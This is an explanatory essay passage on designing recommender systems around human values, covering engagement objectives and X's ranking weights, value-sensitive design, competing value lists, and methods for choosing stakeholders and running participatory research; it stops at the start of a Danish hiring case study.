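# Designing recommender systems around human values: from asking people what matters to setting what the system optimises

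## What recommender systems optimise and what it means to design for values

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person. Recommenders choose the posts in a social media feed, the next song on a streaming service and the stories in a news app, and similar software ranks products, loans and job candidates. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a typed query, using data about the user and the items. Its builders decide what it should predict from those data and which predictions should count most.

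Designing a recommender around human values means making those decisions according to what matters to the people they affect, whom the research literature calls stakeholders. They include users, musicians whose songs the system plays or leaves out, and people who may be affected without ever opening the app, such as the subjects of a news story. Much of the difficulty is that a ranking algorithm maximises a number, while people describe what matters to them in words such as fairness, privacy or learning.

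### How a recommender works

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes, in simplified form, the steps most commercial recommenders share. Several contributors worked at Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, so the description draws on inside experience. A recommender starts with a pool of items, which may be a news organisation's own articles, tracks that publishers supply to a music service, or whatever users post on a social network. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. When a person opens the app, a fast, rough search narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates.

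A slower model then predicts how this particular person would respond to each candidate: the chance of a click, a share, a comment. The system combines the predictions into one score per item, typically a weighted sum:

score = (weight₁ × chance of response₁) + (weight₂ × chance of response₂) + … + other signals

The other signals can include the credibility of a source or the variety of a playlist. The system sorts the candidates by score and keeps the top ones. Many systems then re-rank the selected items by comparing them with each other and reordering them, for example so that one topic does not fill the screen.

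The social network X, formerly Twitter, has publicly disclosed how its recommender system works in unusual detail. In 2023 it became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. In August 2026 it released far more code, including the weights on different signals, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relays a TechCrunch story. X's documentation describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities, which is the formula above.

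*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one blogger's walk-through of the August code, follows a single request through the system. The system starts with a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, in case some posts fail a later visibility check. The model makes about sixty predictions for each post, including a like, a reply, a mute and a report to moderators. A like carried a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234.

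Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take an action, not the number of other viewers who have already taken it. People misread the weights when they circulated the claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are rare, so the predicted chance of one is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the order.

The system also adjusts the weighted sum. If several posts by one author are candidates, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow lose a quarter of their score.

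### How the objective changes the order

The objective is the quantity that the ranking algorithm maximises. To see how much depends on it, suppose a feed has three candidate posts for one reader, with the invented predictions below. The last column applies X's August weights for likes and replies and ignores the rest of the formula.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance the reader would call it worth their time | Score from likes and replies |
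|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A provocative political claim | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| An explainer on the city budget | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

With the same posts, reader and predictions, the ranking changes with the objective. Ranking by likes alone puts the photo first and the political claim last. Ranking by the weighted sum of likes and replies puts the political claim first and the explainer last. Ranking by the predicted survey answer puts the explainer first and the political claim last.

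Facebook has collected data like that in the survey column by asking users whether individual posts were worth their time. Stray and colleagues report that companies commonly train models to predict how users who weren't surveyed would answer such questions.

A company can use both scores by multiplying the predicted survey answer by a weight and adding it to the likes-and-replies score. At a weight of 0.3, the political claim still leads with 0.315, against 0.27 for the photo and 0.26 for the explainer. At 0.5, the explainer leads with 0.38 and the claim falls to last place with 0.345. Whoever picks the weight decides how much readers' considered judgement counts relative to their habits.

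Companies also keep changing the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from December 2026, Mick tracks the weight on a predicted "not interested" response through X's successive releases. It went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in four steps, by which time the weight on a like was 0.708.

The list of weights also doesn't show every preference in the system, because the predictions come from a model that learned from past behaviour. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute on an earlier 2026 release, argues that X's political leanings now come from this model. Older code contained explicit references to Elon Musk's posts and to the two American parties. In the newer version, on the institute's reading, the model learned that posts with many likes, replies and reposts are likely to interest others, and populist accounts get a disproportionate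 share of those reactions.

### Engagement and what it leaves out

Most recommenders optimise mainly for some form of engagement. In everyday use, engagement means roughly that people keep coming back. Stray and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a set of behaviours that users produce in the normal course of using a platform and that somebody thinks correlate with value to the user, the platform or another stakeholder. Clicks, watch time and comments qualify, but survey answers do not, because filling in a survey is not part of normal use.

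Under this definition, engagement is still useful evidence of what people value. A person who plays a song to the end probably enjoyed it, and a platform can collect far more data on behaviour than survey answers. But the correlation between engagement and what people value can fail in exactly the cases that matter. For example, people may reply to a post out of interest or fury, and a ranking formula that gives replies a weight of 5 rewards the post either way.

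Objectives of this kind can also have effects that they don't measure. Nature Asia (2026), in a press release on a study of nearly 5,000 X users by Gauthier and colleagues, reports that turning on the platform's algorithmic feed may shift users' political opinions in a conservative direction. The shift persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. A formula that adds up predicted likes and replies doesn't include political opinion, so a team that watched only the score would not have seen the change.

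Stray and colleagues argue that a platform that stops optimising for engagement, or only removes harmful material, still has to rank its items by some criterion. A rule against false news, for example, doesn't help an editor choose among ten thousand true stories. They give two reasons for speaking of values as well as harms. An objective has to specify what is good, which a list of things to avoid does not do, and attention to harms alone overlooks the good a recommender could do.

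### Value-sensitive design

The best-known method for bringing such questions into engineering is value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed at the University of Washington from the 1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", and recommender researchers have largely adopted that wording. The definition is deliberately broad, and Friedman and colleagues' examples range from friendship and clean air to morning tea.

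Critics have found value sensitive design's notion of values too broad. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that it mixes up what people happen to prefer with what morally matters. The objection has some force for recommenders, because a taste for celebrity gossip and a wish for privacy would both count as values, but only the first shows up clearly in clicks. However, one of the method's standard questions for designers is whether moral values should outweigh the others. In later work, Friedman also committed the method to human well-being, justice and dignity.

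The method has three kinds of investigation, and designers go back and forth between them. For example, a music service that wants to treat new musicians fairly could use this method.

- **Conceptual investigation** asks who the stakeholders are, what the value means and how to weigh it against others. It separates direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect ones, who feel its effects without using it. For the music service: does fair exposure mean the same number of plays for every newcomer, or the same chance for newcomers whose music suits the listener equally well?
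- **Empirical investigation** studies people, by interview, survey, experiment or observation. It also compares what they say with what they do. For the music service: do listeners who say they want to discover new artists skip them when they come up?
- **Technical investigation** studies the technology itself, and which values its properties help or hinder; it can then go on to design something better. For the music service: does a model that learned from past plays score a song low merely because nobody has played it yet?

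One of Friedman and colleagues' case studies, on informed consent to cookies, produced working software. Cookies are small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. The team broke informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then judged Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against those criteria over five years, starting from 1995, and found that in 1999 the browsers still accepted every cookie by default without telling the user.

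So they redesigned the open-source Mozilla browser. A sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, and clicking an entry opened its controls. Trials with the new design led them to revise the concept by adding a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent start to answer by rote.

The cookie project had the advantage that its value could be expressed through something on the screen, such as a notice or button, that users can see and designers can check against a criterion. Some recommender values, such as user control, can be expressed this way too. But fair exposure has to affect the order of millions of different lists, so someone must turn it into numbers.

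### From value to outcome

Stray and colleagues describe a chain from values to outcomes. People choose a metric to represent a value, the metric shapes which items the recommender selects, users engage with some of those items, and over time this shapes outcomes in their lives. Two further distinctions make the chain more useful for judging real projects. A *goal* is what the value requires of one particular system, and it comes before any number. A *measure* is a number that shows how well the system serves the value. It differs from the *objective*, which is what the system optimises, because a team can track a measure for years without letting it affect the ranking. The chain then has five links: value, goal, measure, objective and outcome.

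For example, the value might be that new musicians deserve a fair chance of being heard. For a service with a weekly discovery playlist, the goal could be that artists in their first year appear there as often as established artists whose music suits the listener equally well. The measure could be the newcomers' share of playlist places divided by their share of the suitable candidates, so that 1 means parity. Engineers could then change the objective by adding a bonus for newcomers to the score or setting places aside for them in the re-ranking. The outcome is whether those musicians gain listeners who come back.

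Each step can go wrong separately. If the measure counts every playlist position equally, the system can reach parity by putting all the newcomers at the end, where few people listen. Even if the measure gives earlier positions more weight, newcomers may get their share of plays without gaining a lasting audience.

X's code contains a mechanism much like the bonus. In the August version, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes it, the ranker can lift one post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. According to Mick, by December the mechanism covered accounts with up to 50,000 followers. It is hard to tell from the mechanism alone whether it serves fairness, because a company would want something similar just to collect data on posts for which its model has too little information. In terms of the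 chain, X has changed the ranking, but we can only guess at the value and the goal behind the change.

### Few worked examples, and two different gaps

Few published projects go all the way from asking people what matters to setting what the system optimises. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) credit Stray and colleagues with making the case for eliciting values from many perspectives and building them into the design, but add that the field has few examples of how to do it in practice. They attribute part of the problem to how designers usually work. Designers spot an opportunity, try out ideas on stored data, perhaps show an early version to a few users, and then run a live test that they judge by clicks, viewing time or purchases. Users are brought in to evaluate someone else's idea, and can respond only in the ways the designers decided to record. Ekstrand,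 Razi and colleagues also think that serious involvement of other stakeholders, such as the artists and authors whom the literature calls providers, is still at a very early stage.

Stray and colleagues also found little public documentation of large companies building values into their recommenders, so they made up an example from their collective experience. In it, a news platform sets out to show more politically diverse articles. Its team studies possible side effects, develops a metric, compares designs, changes the ranking, tests the change and argues for it internally, limits how far later changes may undo it, and continues monitoring.

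X's releases have since improved the record, mostly by letting outsiders read each weight in an objective, but they show much less about how X arrived at that objective. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found one change documented from end to end, a bonus that raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other.

Complaints about a "gap" between values and recommenders combine two different problems. In research projects, a team often interviews people, writes up their values and perhaps proposes some measures, but never changes a running system. One obstacle is technical. *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (2025) calls translating values into metrics a persistent challenge, and notes that many of the 36 values in one catalogue have no established measure. Another obstacle is access, since few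 researchers have a recommender with real users to alter. Some now build their own. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed that Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta made for the social network Bluesky, in which users can inspect and change the ranking.

Companies, by contrast, own the system, the data and the engineers, but may not give the values they profess any weight in what they optimise. Friedman and colleagues' distinction between what people say and what they do applies here to a whole organisation. Better interview methods would do little to close this gap, because a company can know exactly what its users value and still rank by something else.

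The evidence needed is different too. A paper usually makes clear how far its project got. To compare a company's words with its objective, an outsider needs to see the objective, and even X's code shows it only partly. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that fish for replies, with a description stating that the ranking does not count predicted replies to such posts. Mick found that the code for checking the labels was switched on, and thinks the penalty probably is as well, but the public code does not include the last switch that would apply the penalty.

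## Drawing up a list of values from several disciplines

A team needs candidate values before it can turn any of them into a goal or a measure, and few teams start without existing ideas about what those values are. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied value-sensitive design to AI. The researchers in those studies took most of their values from existing literature or their own ethical outlook, and fewer from the people they studied. The people who write the lists in that literature therefore influence which values a project considers.

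### How Stray and colleagues made their list

Stray and colleagues wrote a list of values specifically for recommenders. Their 2022 preprint had 21 authors, and the 2024 journal version added one more. The group included people from companies, the BBC, universities and civil society groups such as the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with about 100 member organisations.

A search for earlier compilations found four. One was a survey of policy documents on AI ethics, and another was a large BBC project on what its audience values. The other two, a set of well-being metrics for AI and a process for designing systems ethically, came from the engineers' association IEEE.

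After merging these, Stray and colleagues consulted about 40 people from the Partnership's member organisations. In a survey described in the preprint, each participant picked a type of recommender, such as social media or a news aggregator, and rated how important each value was for it. The participants then discussed the values in small groups at a workshop. Of the 29 who gave their background, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all participants were based in the United States.

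The authors had expected this American bias and tried to offset it by adding three bodies of ethical thought. They took the philosopher Shannon Vallor's "techno-moral virtues" from virtue ethics, the study of the character traits a good life needs. They also added the ethic of care, which stresses responsibilities to particular people, and African philosophies that emphasise the bonds between people. They then pooled everything, including the workshop transcripts and the literature participants had sent in, and merged and edited the entries over several rounds.

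The main difficulty was choosing the level of detail. The authors wanted entries more specific than "do good" but less specific than a particular metric, and they had to decide which values to merge. Mental health, physical health and well-being each have their own entry, but fairness, equality and equity share one. That single entry therefore covers both the view that fairness means treating everyone alike and the view that it means making up for disadvantage.

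The resulting list has 32 values under six themes: usefulness (3 values), well-being (11), legal and human rights (7), public discourse (5), safety (1) and societal values (5). An appendix interprets 31 of them for recommenders and suggests indicators and design changes. It omits entertainment, which is odd given how many recommenders choose films and songs. The table shows shortened versions of seven of the entries.

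| Value | Example indicator | Example design change |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Agreement with "I feel in control of my news feed" | Controls for adjusting the recommendations |
| Recognition | A social inclusion questionnaire, with items such as "I have felt accepted by my friends" | LinkedIn's "Celebrate" reaction button |
| Knowledge | Quizzes about the news | News recommenders, trending topics |
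| Accuracy | Share of misinformation among recommended items | Misinformation classifiers; prompts to think about accuracy before sharing |
| Tradition | Percentage of locally produced content | Promotion of cultural events |
| Labour | A questionnaire on how meaningful people find their work | Showing people jobs they would want |
| Progress | The UN Human Development Index | None known to the authors |

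Some of these indicators would be much more useful to an engineer than others. A platform could compute the share of misinformation every day and see it change after adjusting the ranking. Whether people feel accepted by their friends depends on much besides a reaction button. The Human Development Index describes whole countries, so no single platform could expect to see its own effect there. The appendix is most useful as a set of leads to follow up, and it presents its contents as possible interpretations and examples.

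### One word, several meanings

Each discipline also brought its own way of thinking about values. Law treats some of them as rights, meaning that somebody has an obligation to somebody else. Psychology supplied many of the questionnaires in the appendix. Ethics helps separate ends from means. Stray and colleagues note that bioethicists often treat respect for autonomy, doing good and justice as primary, while privacy, transparency and control seem to matter largely because they contribute to these.

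Researchers in different disciplines can also use the same word to mean different things. Suppose a news app shows a reader ten stories on ten topics, all from one newspaper group and all about the country's majority culture. Some might call this selection diverse because it covers many topics, while others might not because the stories share an owner and a culture.

An engineer who measures diversity by how little the items resemble each other would probably call the app's recommendations diverse. A psychologist would ask whether the reader perceives variety and is satisfied with it, and the app might pass that test too. Stray and colleagues report that more diversity usually increases satisfaction, at least up to a point.

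Scholars of journalism would be less happy. On one definition in the appendix, diversity matters because citizens in a democracy form their view of the world from a range of sources, and this reader has only one source. Newsrooms may also pursue diversity for different purposes, such as widening readers' choice, encouraging tolerance or challenging the status quo. The appendix's legal definition, taken from a UNESCO convention, concerns the many ways in which the cultures of groups and societies are expressed. The app fails by that standard because minority cultures are absent.

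An economist would point out that a streaming service has to give its less popular artists enough exposure to make staying worthwhile, and that the same applies to small publishers in a news app. An ethicist would ask whether the app distributes attention fairly among producers. These concerns can look alike, but they differ when a neglected publisher has nowhere else to go. The publisher will stay however little exposure it gets, so the app can treat it unfairly without risking its departure.

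A team that puts "diversity" on its list still has to decide whom the diversity is for. A list that draws on several disciplines helps by showing the options, and the team's choice affects whether it later counts topics, sources, cultures or producers.

### Schwartz's circle

The appendix has no column showing which values conflict. Stray and colleagues discuss some of these conflicts in their text, for example that letting people say anything they like can make others feel unsafe, but a designer who works only from the entries has to find them one at a time.

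The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values puts these relations at its centre. The current version has 19 values, which Schwartz arranges in a circle. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, so a person can usually pursue them together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. They fall into four broad groups:

- **Openness to change** covers independent thought and action, novelty and pleasure.
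- **Self-enhancement** covers achievement, power over people and resources, and protecting one's public image.
- **Conservation**, opposite openness to change, covers security, tradition and conformity.
- **Self-transcendence**, opposite self-enhancement, covers caring for people close to oneself and concern for everyone else and for nature.

The order around the circle comes from survey answers. People who give one value high priority tend to give its neighbours high priority too, and to give less weight to the values opposite it.

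*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to rank people's feeds by the values that posts express. The researchers also considered two longer lists from earlier projects, a collection of more than 200,000 values, rights and duties, and Alexandria, a library built from six value systems. Alexandria is broad, but it doesn't encode which values conflict, and this matters because a ranking algorithm can move some posts up only by moving others down. The researchers wanted what they call structural coverage, meaning a set that spans the main ways in which people's values differ, so that more specific values can count as special cases of those in the set.

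Another advantage of Schwartz's values is that researchers have tested them extensively in different populations. People's general priorities also predict their behaviour in areas as different as voting and cooperation. This makes it more plausible to ask people about their values in general and apply the answers to a feed.

The theory has a drawback for recommender design, though, because it describes what motivates individuals. A listener who cares about equality will give high priority to concern for others, but a music service can't use that to judge whether its playlists treat new artists fairly. Accuracy and transparency are likewise properties of a system and its contents, and the circle doesn't list them separately. The theory also includes dominance because some people seek power over others, but that isn't a good reason for a recommender to promote it.

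### Asking an audience about life

The BBC based its list on research with the people it serves. Kerlin (2021), a BBC researcher, describes the project in a booklet for colleagues who design products and services. The team reviewed more than 100 academic papers and drew on Schwartz, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's work on motivation. It then ran 20 in-depth interviews, five focus groups and surveys with more than 500 responses, all with people aged 16 to 34. The team derived 14 values from these data.

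Kerlin's reason for asking about values is that people can usually say what they consider important, but find it hard to name the needs behind what they do. Behaviour is easy to observe, but two people can do the same thing for different reasons. The list uses phrases such as "being safe and well", "understanding myself" and "receiving recognition". According to the BBC's *Human Values Research* (2021), the team tested the language in further focus groups and interviews.

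The booklet breaks each value down into the need behind it and what people must have, do and be to satisfy that need. For "being safe and well", the things people must have include cues that help them stop binge-watching, and one question for designers is how to promote well-being over attention. A product team can apply that question directly when discussing autoplay, which would be harder to do with a position on Schwartz's circle.

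The project also found that people's priorities change over their lives and in response to events. Starting a family, for instance, makes safety more pressing. The BBC's *Being healthy and safe* (2021) describes how anxiety during the COVID-19 pandemic changed how important many values were to huge numbers of people at once. The 14 values may therefore stay the same while their relative importance changes, and a recommender team that asks users about their priorities only once could end up optimising for outdated ones.

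In an interview with Strickler, *BBC Senior Research Scientist Lianne Kerlin on moving to a world beyond consumption*, Kerlin also said the BBC could build a metric around a value such as "understanding myself" and see how well it delivers that value to its audience. In the chain from value to outcome, this metric would be a measure but not yet an objective.

The BBC work clearly influenced the list by Stray and colleagues, who included Kerlin. Seven of the 31 appendix entries cite it, six of them in the well-being theme. That theme is supported by unusually good evidence from ordinary people, though if the booklet is representative, they were under 35.

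### Experts' concerns and local meanings

Critics of value lists have long worried that experts write down their own concerns. Cociancig and Heuer set out the 13 values that the founders of value-sensitive design listed for designers to consider. Four of them protect a person's control over their own affairs: autonomy, privacy, property and informed consent. Another four concern how a system treats people: accountability, courtesy, freedom from bias and universal usability. The other five are welfare, trust, identity, calmness and care for the environment. The BBC's list of 14 values includes pleasure, recognition and inspiration, which have no obvious counterpart among these 13, but it has no obvious counterpart to accountability, informed consent or freedom from bias.

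This could mean that experts overlook much of what people care about, but the BBC asked about life in general. Few people would mention the accountability of software when asked what matters in life, even if they would be angry to lose a loan because of it. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) similarly says that people affected by a system have trouble feeling a need for values that experts consider important. Both kinds of list leave things out, which is a good reason to use them together, as Stray and colleagues did.

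A published list can also narrow what researchers look for. Of the 37 studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, 17 dealt with autonomy, 15 with privacy and none with universal usability, although it is on the founders' list. Values that came from the people concerned were often more specific, such as teenagers' privacy.

Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche pressed this objection in 2009, arguing that designers should first study how people express values locally, because they may miss this if they begin with a classification. Alan Borning, a co-author of a founding paper of value-sensitive design, and Michael Muller argued in 2012 that the method leaned towards Western, liberal and civic values, a criticism summarised in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019). They proposed keeping lists of values but putting each one in context.

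The founders have moved some way towards this position. According to Cociancig and Heuer, they first vaguely allowed that values might be universal, then asserted that some are, and later said that the method has no definitive answer. Stray and colleagues say from the outset that the values they list are not global or universally applicable, and they don't rank them. They also report who attended the workshop and where those people were based, which gives readers some of the context that Borning and Muller asked for.

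But disclosing a bias doesn't remove it, and adding literature from other traditions only partly helps. African philosophy appears in the appendix under care, compassion and empathy, through the Ubuntu idea that a person is "a person through others". The example indicator for that entry is the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire with items such as "I find it easy to put myself in somebody else's shoes". This indicator measures one individual's empathy, so it leaves out Ubuntu's distinctive idea that relationships make people who they are.

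### Which values ought to count?

Noëmi Manders-Huits objects that value-sensitive design cannot tell moral values from what *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) quotes as "mere preferences, wishes and whims". This objection would apply even to a list that captured every local meaning. Suppose a company is building a recommender that suggests job candidates, and interviews show that recruiters value candidates who went to the same universities as they did. Even if this finding is accurate, it doesn't follow that the system ought to serve the recruiters' preference. The company needs a further premise about which preferences deserve weight, and value-sensitive design doesn't supply one. Philosophers call reasoning without such a premise the naturalistic fallacy. The same problem arises when values conflict, because knowing how strongly each side feels doesn't settle who should give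 way.

Manders-Huits, and later Jacobs and Huldtgren, concluded that designers should combine the method with an explicit ethical theory. Several versions now exist:

- **Virtue ethics:** *Design Patterns for the Common Good* draws on moral traditions that many people already use as a guide.
- **Care ethics:** Aimee van Wynsberghe's approach to healthcare robots, which *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes, judges a design by attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness.
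- **The capability approach:** *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* turns to a theory that asks what people are actually able to do and be.

Any of these theories would give the company grounds for overruling the recruiters. A capability theorist, for example, would point to the opportunities that other applicants lose. The theories disagree on harder cases. If someone wants comfort viewing every evening, a capability theorist may not object as long as the person could easily choose something else, while a virtue ethicist may worry about the habits the recommender is helping to form.

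Friedman and Hendry, defending the original method, reply that moral debate is "rife with disagreement" and that leaving the theory open makes the method adaptable. Van Wynsberghe's work partly supports them, because this openness left room for care ethics. Manders-Huits also left the theory open in more practical work, a paper with Zimmer about two attempts to bring ethical thinking into technical teams. They ask teams to state their moral stance and make well-considered judgements, without telling them which stance to take. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a structured review, classes the paper as having a "weak normative orientation".

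The two main lines of criticism are in tension. Borning and Muller worry that designers claim too much authority over other people's values. Manders-Huits wants a standard by which designers can reject some of those values, but any such standard gives more authority to whoever chooses and applies it. A project that adopts a strong theory to answer Manders-Huits is therefore more open to Borning and Muller's criticism.

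Yetim (2011), in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, offers a possible solution. Discourse ethics, developed mainly by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in open argument. On this view, designers need to organise a discussion in which people give each other reasons, without having to pick a winning theory or accept every preference. The recruiters would have to justify their preference to applicants from other universities, and would probably struggle.

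For a recommender with hundreds of millions of users, somebody still has to decide who takes part and what happens when participants can't agree. Stray and colleagues list this as an open problem. They see their values and indicators as prerequisites for such a process, but acknowledge that they haven't provided one.

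## Choosing whom to ask and running the interviews and workshops

A team that wants to know what people value in a recommender usually starts with the users, who are easy to reach and whose clicks supply its data. But users tend to think about their own side of the service. When Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked users how recommendations could be unfair, in *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, very few had considered fairness to providers, such as musicians on Spotify or sellers on Amazon. After a short discussion, many said it was important to them. A team that interviews only users can therefore miss a concern that those users would share if someone raised it.

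### Six types of stakeholder

Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, give a fuller list of people to ask. They distinguish six types of stakeholder by their relation to the recommended items, and illustrate most of them with examples from a hypothetical music streaming service.

| Type | Who belongs to it | In the music service | Sample goals |
|---|---|---|---|
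| Consumers | People who receive the recommendations | Listeners | Enjoyment, well-being, personal development |
| Providers | People or bodies behind the recommended items | Artists, record labels | Income, recognition, market development |
| Upstream | People whom the system affects through the providers | Songwriters | Royalties, recognition |
| Downstream | People whom the consumers' choices affect | Concert venues | Ticket sales, planning their schedules |
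| System | The organisation that runs the recommender | The streaming company | Revenue, customer loyalty |
| Third parties | Outsiders with an interest in how the system operates | None given | None given |

For third parties, Burke and colleagues turn to recruitment, where government agencies enforce laws against discrimination.

The boundaries between these roles are less clear than the table suggests. Burke and colleagues call the artist a provider in their text, because the artist's performance is what the service recommends, but their table lists the label as the provider and places the artist upstream. The distinction matters when choosing whom to interview, because a streaming company that deals mainly with labels might interview only them and hear a lot about market development but little about recognition.

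A group's type depends on who receives the recommendations, who may not be the paying customer. If software suggests candidates to a recruitment agency's recruiters, the recruiters are the consumers, the job seekers are the providers, and the company that pays to fill the vacancy is downstream. When a system suggests children's books to teachers, the children who read them are downstream and may never see a recommendation.

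Ekstrand and colleagues also name the subjects of an item, such as a community in the news. These people would probably count as third parties in the six-part scheme, but Burke and colleagues illustrate that type mainly with regulators. A news organisation that used the scheme as a checklist could therefore easily overlook the people it reports on.

### How one group leads to the next

Burke and colleagues divide the evaluation of a recommender with several stakeholder groups into four stages. A team identifies the stakeholders, finds out their values and goals, turns these into metrics and, if it needs a single verdict, combines the metrics into an overall score. Burke and colleagues expect teams to go back and forth between stages, for example when they learn from an interview about a group nobody had thought of. They write for teams whose recommender already exists, and point out that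 a team can audit the recommender's effects on each group without feeding the results back into the algorithm.

For the first stage, Burke and colleagues recommend starting with the organisation that runs the system. Its staff know who receives the recommendations and where the items come from, and its legal department can name the relevant regulators. The organisation can also help reach providers, as well as consumers through user panels or mailing lists. Consumers can then identify people downstream, and providers can identify people upstream. For example, a listener might mention the venues where she hears artists she discovered on the service, and a singer might mention her songwriters. Burke and colleagues also advise reading about similar systems, partly because a company's market research may under-represent some groups.

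This order is practical, but it gives the company a lot of influence over who takes part. If neither its staff nor the consumers and providers they introduce think of a group, that group can be included only if it comes up in the reading.

Burke and colleagues suggest recruiting until saturation, the point at which further participants reveal no new values, goals or ways of using the system. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the idea to a 1967 book by the sociologists Glaser and Strauss. According to *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson analysed 60 interviews with fairly similar people and had found the themes by the twelfth. Hagaman and Wutich needed 20 to 40 interviews to find themes that ran across several sites and cultures. Francis and colleagues proposed a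 stopping rule that a team can fix in advance. The team analyses an initial batch of, say, ten interviews, then stops once three more in a row add nothing new. For focus groups, *What about N?* reports that textbooks generally recommend two to five groups per category of participant.

These numbers apply to each stakeholder group separately, since a team can learn little about what songwriters want from twelve interviews with listeners. A music service that interviewed twelve people in each of five groups would need 60 interviews. Saturation also depends on whom the team recruits. If the team interviews only people who use the service every day, new themes may stop appearing after twenty interviews, even though occasional listeners might have raised others.

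Critics also find saturation vague. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes an alternative, information power, under which a study needs fewer participants if its aim is narrow, its participants closely match that aim and the conversations are rich. By that standard, a study of whether new folk musicians feel fairly treated could be much smaller than a study of what everybody wants from streaming.

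### Four levels of participation

Recruiting the right people doesn't settle how much influence they will have. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a spectrum with four levels.

| Level | What people do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions or preferences when designers ask | The designers |
| Involvement | Contribute more substantially to particular decisions | The designers, with this input |
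| Participation | Guide the design process, and may set its agenda | People and designers together |
| Co-production | Help decide the project's goals and outcomes | Everyone, with an equal say |

Suppose the music service wants to treat new musicians fairly. For consultation, it might ask them what they think of its discovery playlist. For involvement, it might discuss several possible measures of fair exposure with them, and the engineers would then choose among them. With participation, the musicians could raise an issue the service had not planned to discuss, such as which data it uses. With co-production, they would have as much authority as the designers to decide what the system optimises and whether test results are good enough to launch it.

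Ekstrand and colleagues place co-design at the level of participation. Participatory design, which grew out of Scandinavian trade union projects on workplace technology, usually aims for co-production. They also distinguish the power to do something with a finished product from power over how it is made. A listener who can adjust a slider has only the first kind, because someone else decided what the slider does.

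Ekstrand and colleagues argue for sharing this power partly because any system that promotes "social good" must depend on a judgement about what is good, and designers who make that judgement alone may impose it on people who disagree. They also want teachers to help design the machine-learning objective as well as the interface, because teachers know their classes and how they teach. Some of the researchers had interviewed teachers who struggled to find suitable non-fiction for their pupils with Google, and who wanted to filter texts by reading level and match them to the curriculum. Ekstrand and colleagues also hypothesise that people will trust a recommender more if their community had a say in it.

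Knowledge is also a reason to involve designers, because few participants know how recommenders work. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that even experienced designers can find the metrics hard to interpret. Some problems are also invisible to any one participant. For example, a musician can't tell, even from all of one listener's playlists, whether the service gives musicians equal opportunity. Ekstrand and colleagues say designers should contribute their expertise without having the final word. This division of labour seems right, but it depends on tools for explaining metrics to non-experts, which they list as a research need.

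Co-design is harder at scale because nobody can bring a global platform's users and providers into one design team. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore propose beginning with small systems for well-defined purposes. They think that global designs will probably combine the results of many local efforts. This leaves open who would combine them, and whoever did would hold much of the power that co-design is supposed to share.

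Limited time and money restrict participation even in small projects. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners who had run participatory projects. Academics described pressure to publish quickly and funding that could run out, while people in industry had to fit the work to management's targets. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Participants have limited time too, and few would want to attend every meeting about a ranking algorithm.

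Delgado and colleagues also reviewed 80 self-described participatory projects and found that most amounted to consultation. All 80 let participants shape the user interface, but only eight took their input on matters such as the type of model, its objective or its decision thresholds. In 74 projects, the leaders chose most of the participants. No project let participants reject AI altogether, though a project that had dropped AI would not have been in the sample. Ekstrand and colleagues, by contrast, want teams to begin without assuming that a recommender is needed.

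### Interviews at a Danish recruitment agency

In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) applied the multi-stakeholder approach at Jobindex, where Kaya works. Jobindex runs Denmark's largest job portal. Its recommender compares the text of a job advertisement with CVs from a database of more than 160,000 and suggests candidates to Jobindex's recruiters, who then contact suitable people and encourage them to apply.

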